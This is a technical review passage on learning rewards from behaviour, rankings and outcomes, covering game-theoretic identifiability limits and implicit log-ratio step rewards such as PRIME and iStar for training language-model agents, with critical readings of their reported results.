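Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, let the learner create the variation itself. In one example, a ranger chooses a patrol policy and a poacher responds. If the ranger always guards the north and the poacher goes south, the poacher may prefer the animals there or may only be avoiding the patrol. Guarding the south for a while could show which. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, even unlimited observations under one fixed policy can't guarantee that the learner will choose a good policy. Their algorithm varies the patrol to learn the poacher's reward, and its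 shortfall shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ interactions, the best possible rate.

These limits apply to learning from behaviour. An outcome for every joint move would determine that move's value, so regression on those scores would not have the same ambiguity. A similar ambiguity arises if the learner omits the opponent's moves or has data against only one unchanging opponent.

### Limits that apply only to rankings

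Rankings have a further weakness in games because an equilibrium may require players to randomise. Suppose one player chooses up or down and the other chooses left or right, with these scores for the first player and the opposite scores for the second:

| | True score against left | True score against right | Learned score against left | Learned score against right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
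| Down | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The learned scores are in the correct order. In the true game, the first player should choose up a third of the time, which guarantees an average of 2. A player who relied on the learned scores would choose up only a quarter of the time, and an opponent who noticed could reduce the average to 1.75 by always choosing left. Regression on exact scores for all four joint moves would avoid this loss.

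*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves that only two kinds of change to a player's scores preserve the equilibria of every game: multiplying all the scores by a positive constant, and adding an amount that depends only on what the other players do. For example, adding 10 to the learner's score whenever the opponent plays rock preserves the equilibria, because the learner can't affect whether the opponent plays rock. A noiseless ranking stays the same under many other changes to the scores, so it can't guarantee the right equilibrium.

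Rankings also make it harder to keep up with a changing environment. Suppose action A beats action B by 0.1 in 60% of rounds, and B beats A by 1 in the rest, so B is better on average. If the margins were swapped, A would be better, but noiseless rankings of the actions in each round would look the same. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that with rankings of this kind, regret must in general grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the rankings contain a limited amount of noise. With numerical scores, standard methods achieve slower growth.

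Rankings allow slower growth if the scores change little over time, or if the learner sees noisy rankings of every action's average score so far. When all players use the resulting algorithms, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because it allows the players' moves to be coordinated and requires only that no player would gain by committing to one fixed move in advance.

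## Training language-model agents from successful and failed attempts

A language-model agent deals with websites, tools and customers whose behaviour it can't control. A checker judges the whole attempt by comparing the final answer with the correct one, running a program's tests or inspecting the product the agent bought. It returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

One way to score each step is to sample several continuations from it and count how many succeed. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates that an answer with ten steps and eight continuations per step requires 80 extra generations. Their method learns step rewards using only labels for whether each complete answer is correct, because its reward for the whole answer splits into steps automatically.

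### The log-ratio as a reward

A language model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token at a time, so the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Take two models, a trainable one $\pi_\phi$ and a frozen reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before training. The implicit reward is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is a sum over tokens:

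$$r_\phi(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})} .$$

Training fits the total on the left to the verdicts, and each term on the right then serves as the reward for one token. Adding up the token rewards in a line of a proof, or in one turn of a conversation, gives a reward for that step. At $\beta = 0.05$, a token gets a reward of 0.035 if the trained model assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does. Each term can depend on all the earlier text, so this reward can also work for tasks like the one with keys and doors.

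Write $q_t$ for the sum of the first $t$ terms. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$q_t = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\,\Big|\, y_{\le t}\Big].$$

The exponentiated reward $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ is the probability ratio for the text so far times the ratio for the rest. When the reference model writes the rest, the second ratio averages to 1 because the trained model's probabilities add up to 1. The partial sum over the text so far is therefore a prediction of the final reward, and each token's reward is the change in that prediction, as in RUDDER.

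The prediction is higher than the average return, however. Suppose half of the continuations from some point earn 1 point more than the others. The average is 0.5 above the lower value, but at $\beta = 0.05$ the formula gives 0.97 above it. If only one continuation in a hundred earns the extra point, the formula still gives 0.77 above it.

The identity also holds for any pair of models, trained or not. *From r to Q* (2024) makes the similar point that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. The step rewards are therefore always consistent with their total, but this doesn't show that they credit the right steps.

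### Fitting single verdicts

Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit process reward model. One way to train it is to treat $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$, the logistic function of the total, as the predicted probability of success and minimise the cross-entropy

$$-\,Y\log\sigma(r_\phi(y)) - (1-Y)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\big).$$

This is the yes-or-no counterpart of return regression. For tasks with graded progress scores, *AgentRM* (2025) fits the same log-ratio by squared error, using 16 attempts per task. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) instead averages the returns of all attempts that pass through the same state and action, much as IRCR does, and trains a model to predict these averages.

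Using a log-ratio as the reward causes a problem for cross-entropy because, for each prompt, $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ must average exactly 1 over the reference model's responses. If half of those responses succeed and all the successes have the same reward, then with $\beta = 0.05$ that reward can be at most $0.05\log 2 = 0.035$, a predicted success rate of only 51%. A loss that compares two responses to the same prompt avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between their rewards.

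Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use the cross-entropy version to train language models on mathematics and programming. Their method, PRIME, samples four responses to each prompt and drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the model. It updates the reward model on the verdicts on the responses, then updates the policy using both the verdicts and the token rewards. The filter doesn't solve the problem with tasks where every step must be right, since the model still has to succeed sometimes.

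After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks. RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's verdict with the average verdict of the others, reached 36.9% without token rewards. PRIME reached the same training reward as RLOO in 40% as many steps and about half the time, although each step took 680 seconds instead of 531.

Updating the reward model during training was essential. When Cui and colleagues trained one in advance and then froze it, it started out accurate but became steadily worse at telling correct responses from wrong ones as the policy changed. Initializing the reward model with the policy's own initial weights also worked better than starting from a reward model trained on 500,000 additional examples.

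One of their experiments is less informative about credit assignment than it may seem. They used the learned function either as a baseline, subtracting $q_{t-1}$ from the verdict, or as a reward, adding to it all the token rewards from $t$ onward. The second version did much better. But without discounting, these rewards sum to $r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1}$, so the two versions differ only by $r_\phi(y)$, which is the same for every token in a response. Both versions therefore make the same distinctions between tokens, and the improvement must come from the additional score for the whole response.

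### Fitting pairs of attempts with iStar

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the Bradley–Terry loss to log-ratio rewards. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, extend it to whole trajectories of an agent. In their method, iStar, a step is one complete turn $a_t$, including the agent's written reasoning and the action it takes. Write $h_t$ for everything that came before. The reward for a turn is

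$$r_\phi(h_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the latest snapshot of the agent's policy. Training repeats this loop:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at each task.
2. A checker scores the attempts, and iStar pairs successful attempts $\tau^+$ with failed attempts $\tau^-$ at the same task.
3. iStar updates the reward model on these pairs by minimising
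$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t r_\phi(h_t^+,a_t^+)-\sum_t r_\phi(h_t^-,a_t^-)\Big).$$
4. It computes an advantage for each attempt from the eight outcomes, and an advantage for each turn from the rewards of all turns in those attempts. In both cases it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.
5. It adds the two advantages and updates the policy with a PPO-style rule. The new policy then becomes the snapshot.

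If four of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an attempt-level advantage of 1 and each failure has −1. If a turn in a failed attempt has a reward one standard deviation above average, its total advantage is −1 + 1 = 0, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid it.

Because the reference moves with the policy, a turn's log-ratio reward reaches zero once the policy is as likely to choose that turn as the reward model is. PRIME compares the reward model with the fixed starting model, so a token can keep its reward after the policy has learned to produce it.

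### Results in a shop, a puzzle and conversations

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop, where an agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a request, and on VisualSokoban, where it pushes boxes onto targets. The table gives averages over three seeds for agents built on 7-billion-parameter models. RLOO and GRPO use only the outcome of each attempt, and GiGPO compares actions the agent took from identical states in different attempts.

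| Method | WebShop success | WebShop score | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.5% | 47.3 | 14.1% |
| RLOO | 77.4% | 87.6 | 86.3% |
| GRPO | 80.1% | 89.3 | 85.6% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | 91.3 | Not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 91.2 | 85.9% |
| iStar with RLOO | 86.5% | 93.6 | 91.7% |

iStar's lead over RLOO is about 9 percentage points on WebShop and 5 on VisualSokoban. Its WebShop success rate is only 2.4 points above GiGPO's, less than the standard deviation of either method. It reached RLOO's final WebShop score in about half as many training steps. The researchers report each method's best validation result, which probably makes all of them look somewhat better than they would on new tasks.

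In single runs on VisualSokoban, agents trained with iStar's learned rewards also succeeded more often than agents trained with the game's own step rewards (93.0% versus 87.5%). The game gives 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and subtracts 1 for pushing it off and 0.1 for every move. It gives no immediate signal that a move has trapped a box in a corner, but a reward learned partly from failed attempts can provide one.

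The third test was SOTOPIA, in which agents with private goals negotiate or cooperate in conversation and GPT-4o scores how well they achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. iStar counted scores above 6 as successes. On the hard scenarios, an agent based on Llama 3.1 scored 7.92 when trained with GRPO alone and 8.06 with GRPO and iStar when it talked to a copy of itself. When it talked to GPT-4o, the scores were 6.68 and 7.16. Liu and colleagues call these gains of 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%. The first gain is hardly larger than the variation between seeds.

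### What the comparison with PRIME leaves open

The results on WebShop might suggest that success–failure pairs are better than single verdicts, but iStar differs from PRIME in several other ways:

| | PRIME | iStar |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Single verdicts | Success–failure pairs |
| Unit that gets a reward | Token | Turn |
| Reference model | Fixed starting model | Latest policy snapshot |
| Learned credit for a unit | Its own reward and all later ones | Its own reward only |

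Liu and colleagues also ran a version of iStar that scores individual tokens instead of whole turns. In a single run it succeeded on 82.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 89.1% for ordinary iStar and an average of 81.5% for PRIME. This version still learned from pairs but did only about as well as PRIME, which suggests that most of iStar's advantage comes from scoring whole turns. The comparison lacks a version that scores turns but learns from single verdicts by cross-entropy.

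Liu and colleagues left PRIME out of the other two tests because they considered it applicable only to yes-or-no outcomes. PRIME doesn't require such outcomes. Cui and colleagues used the fraction of tests passed as the outcome for programming tasks, and cross-entropy accepts any target between 0 and 1. iStar reduces every outcome to success or failure before forming pairs, so PRIME could also have used those labels.

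### Is iStar's loss a Bradley–Terry model with step rewards?

Liu and colleagues state that their loss is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry model with a reward for each step. In one sense this is true by definition, because the loss has the Bradley–Terry form and each trajectory's log-ratio is a sum over turns. The stronger interpretation is that the log-ratios recover the task's own rewards, apart from harmless shaping. For the proof, they cite a paper about single tokens, where the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, but an agent's next state also includes a reply from its environment.

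To see why this matters, suppose the task has a true reward $r(s,a)$, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises the expected return minus a penalty of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at each step. Its Q-function and value function satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')\mid s,a],\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives the implicit reward for one step:

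$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t]-V^*(s_t).$$

If the action determines the next state, the expectation is $V^*(s_{t+1})$. The implicit reward is then the true reward with potential shaping, using $V^*$ as the potential. The intermediate values cancel along the trajectory, so the implicit rewards sum to $G(\tau)-V^*(s_0)$. *2D-DPO* (2024) also gives this derivation. Two attempts at the same task share $V^*(s_0)$, so the difference between their log-ratios equals the difference between their returns, and the stronger claim is correct in this case.

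If replies are random, the values no longer cancel completely:

$$G(\tau)=V^*(s_0)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\sum_t\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t]\Big).$$

The last sum measures luck, such as whether a customer can find the order number an agent asks for. Suppose the customer is equally likely to find it or not, and the value of the next state is 0.9 if they do and 0.4 if they don't. The average is 0.65, so the remainder is 0.25 in the first case and −0.25 in the second. The log-ratio for the agent's question is the same in both cases because it compares probabilities of the agent's words, not those of the customer's reply.

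Two attempts usually differ in luck, which affects which one succeeds but doesn't appear in the difference between their log-ratios. A separate reward network that takes the reply as input could account for this luck. Log-ratios would be better suited to labels that compare the quality of decisions, such as the regret labels of Knox and colleagues, than to labels that compare outcomes.

When a task has a single decision and a win-or-lose outcome, luck only adds noise, and with enough success–failure pairs the fitted reward still ranks the better action first. But iStar draws only eight attempts per task, so one lucky reply can noticeably raise the credit given to everything the agent said in that attempt.

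With graded scores, luck can also make the worse action rank higher, as in the example of the safe action and the gamble. Suppose that in SOTOPIA a cautious opening always leads to a score of 6, while a bold one leads to 7 or 0 with equal probability. If only the 7 counts as a success, the pairs favour the bold opening even though its average score is 3.5. The attempt-level advantage can partly correct this if it is computed from the scores themselves.

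The derivation therefore applies to VisualSokoban, where each move has a fixed result, and probably to WebShop, if the simulated shop returns the same page for the same click. It doesn't apply to SOTOPIA, where another language model writes the replies, though the gains there show that the method can still help.

Zhang describes a further problem that arises when the text omits something that affects the outcome. Suppose a website runs in one of two hidden modes with equal probability. In the recorded attempts, the agent clicked button 1 in one mode and button 0 in the other, and it always succeeded. The records would be the same whether button 1 works in both modes and button 0 in only one, or the reverse, but the average benefit of button 1 would be +1/2 in the first case and −1/2 in the second. Zhang therefore treats log-ratios as a proxy for causal credit until researchers check them,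 for instance by restoring a state of both the text and the website and trying other actions from it.

### Later methods

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) avoids the influence of luck by comparing single actions from the same state. It starts with recorded attempts by an expert. At each step, it samples four actions from the agent being trained, removes any equivalent to the expert's, and labels the most probable remaining action as worse than the expert's. The agent doesn't carry out that action, so a random reply can't affect the label.

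On a benchmark of retail customer-service tasks, this raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter model from 21.7% with plain imitation to 41.4%. GRPO, which had to run complete attempts, reached 40.0%. But these labels come from the expert, not from outcomes, so an action that works just as well as the expert's, such as calling a different tool, still counts as a mistake.

Two other papers give reasons to doubt that log-ratios are a good form for the reward. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that implicit rewards trained with DPO can generalise worse to new kinds of data than a reward model with a separate output, possibly because they rely more on superficial features of the wording. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) notes that token-level implicit rewards often generalise poorly, and assigns rewards to turns of a conversation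 instead.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) learns step rewards from outcomes using a small separate network on top of the language model. The paper marks the end of each step with a blank line, but omits these marks for its log-ratio baseline because they would change the token probabilities and therefore the rewards. A log-ratio depends on the exact wording as well as on the decision the wording expresses. Chen and Yuille address this by writing the same action in several formats during training.

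### Pairs and single labels on the same data

The comparison between iStar and PRIME changes too much at once to show which kind of label works better. Yuan and colleagues changed only the loss and the way they selected responses for it. They had a model with 8 billion parameters write eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, and trained implicit reward models on these solutions with several losses. Each reward model then chose the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to new problems, which came from three different language models. It judged every solution by its lowest step reward:

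| Loss | Training labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Success–failure pairs | 50.4% |
| NCA | Success–failure pairs | 49.4% |
| Cross-entropy | Single verdicts, balanced within each problem | 49.0% |
| Cross-entropy | All single verdicts | 48.4% |
| KTO | All single verdicts | 45.7% |

DPO's lead over cross-entropy on all verdicts is 2 points, and balancing the successes and failures for each problem removes about a third of that lead. For comparison, choosing solutions by the untrained model's probabilities gave 45.8%.

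The ranking changes in other settings. When Yuan and colleagues combined the rewards with majority voting, pooling the scores of solutions with the same answer, cross-entropy did best. It also did better with little data. DPO must discard every problem on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, whereas cross-entropy can learn even from one attempt per problem.

These labels come from a checker, so the results apply directly to preferences derived from outcomes. But the results measure how well a reward model selects finished solutions, and a model that does this well may still be a poor source of reward for training an agent.

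For human labels, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, made the closest match. Annotators rated each of two responses to a prompt on a five-point scale and then said which was better and by how much. The researchers trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on each kind of label and tested how often the models picked the better response on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons:

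| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, each pair weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

Weighting the Bradley–Terry loss by the strength of each preference closed most of the gap between Bradley–Terry and regression, and the two then did about equally well. The same should hold for recorded outcomes, where the difference between two scores can serve as the weight, although the scale of the scores would then matter again.

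The benefit of combining ratings and preferences probably doesn't carry over to labels derived from outcomes. When two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so their comparisons contained information that the ratings lacked. Preferences that a program computes by comparing two recorded scores add no information to those scores. Wang and colleagues also converted ratings into preferences, which is closer to how outcome-derived labels arise, and in early experiments the Bradley–Terry models trained on these preferences were comparatively poor.

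*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares Bradley–Terry models with ordinary classifiers, both trained on simulated labels. An existing reward model served as the true reward, and a program used it to compare pairs of responses with a controlled error rate. The classifiers treat every winner as a 1 and every loser as a 0 and ignore which responses were paired. Sun and colleagues measured how much the true reward improved when each model chose the best of 500 responses. Over more than 12,000 runs, the classifiers generally did better and their performance fell less when labels were noisy, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

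This result is closer to learning from outcomes than the human-ratings result is. If every pair contains one success and one failure, labelling winners 1 and losers 0 reproduces the checker's results, so the classifier learns from the same labels as the cross-entropy method. A reliable checker also keeps errors below 10%, the range in which learning from pairs did better. That agrees with DPO's small lead in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

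Sun and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. This finding is harder to apply when the labels are recorded successes and failures, because a comparison across tasks could rank a careless attempt at an easy task above a good attempt at a hard one. iStar's loss can't use pairs from different tasks anyway, because $V^*(s_0)$ cancels only if both attempts start from the same task.
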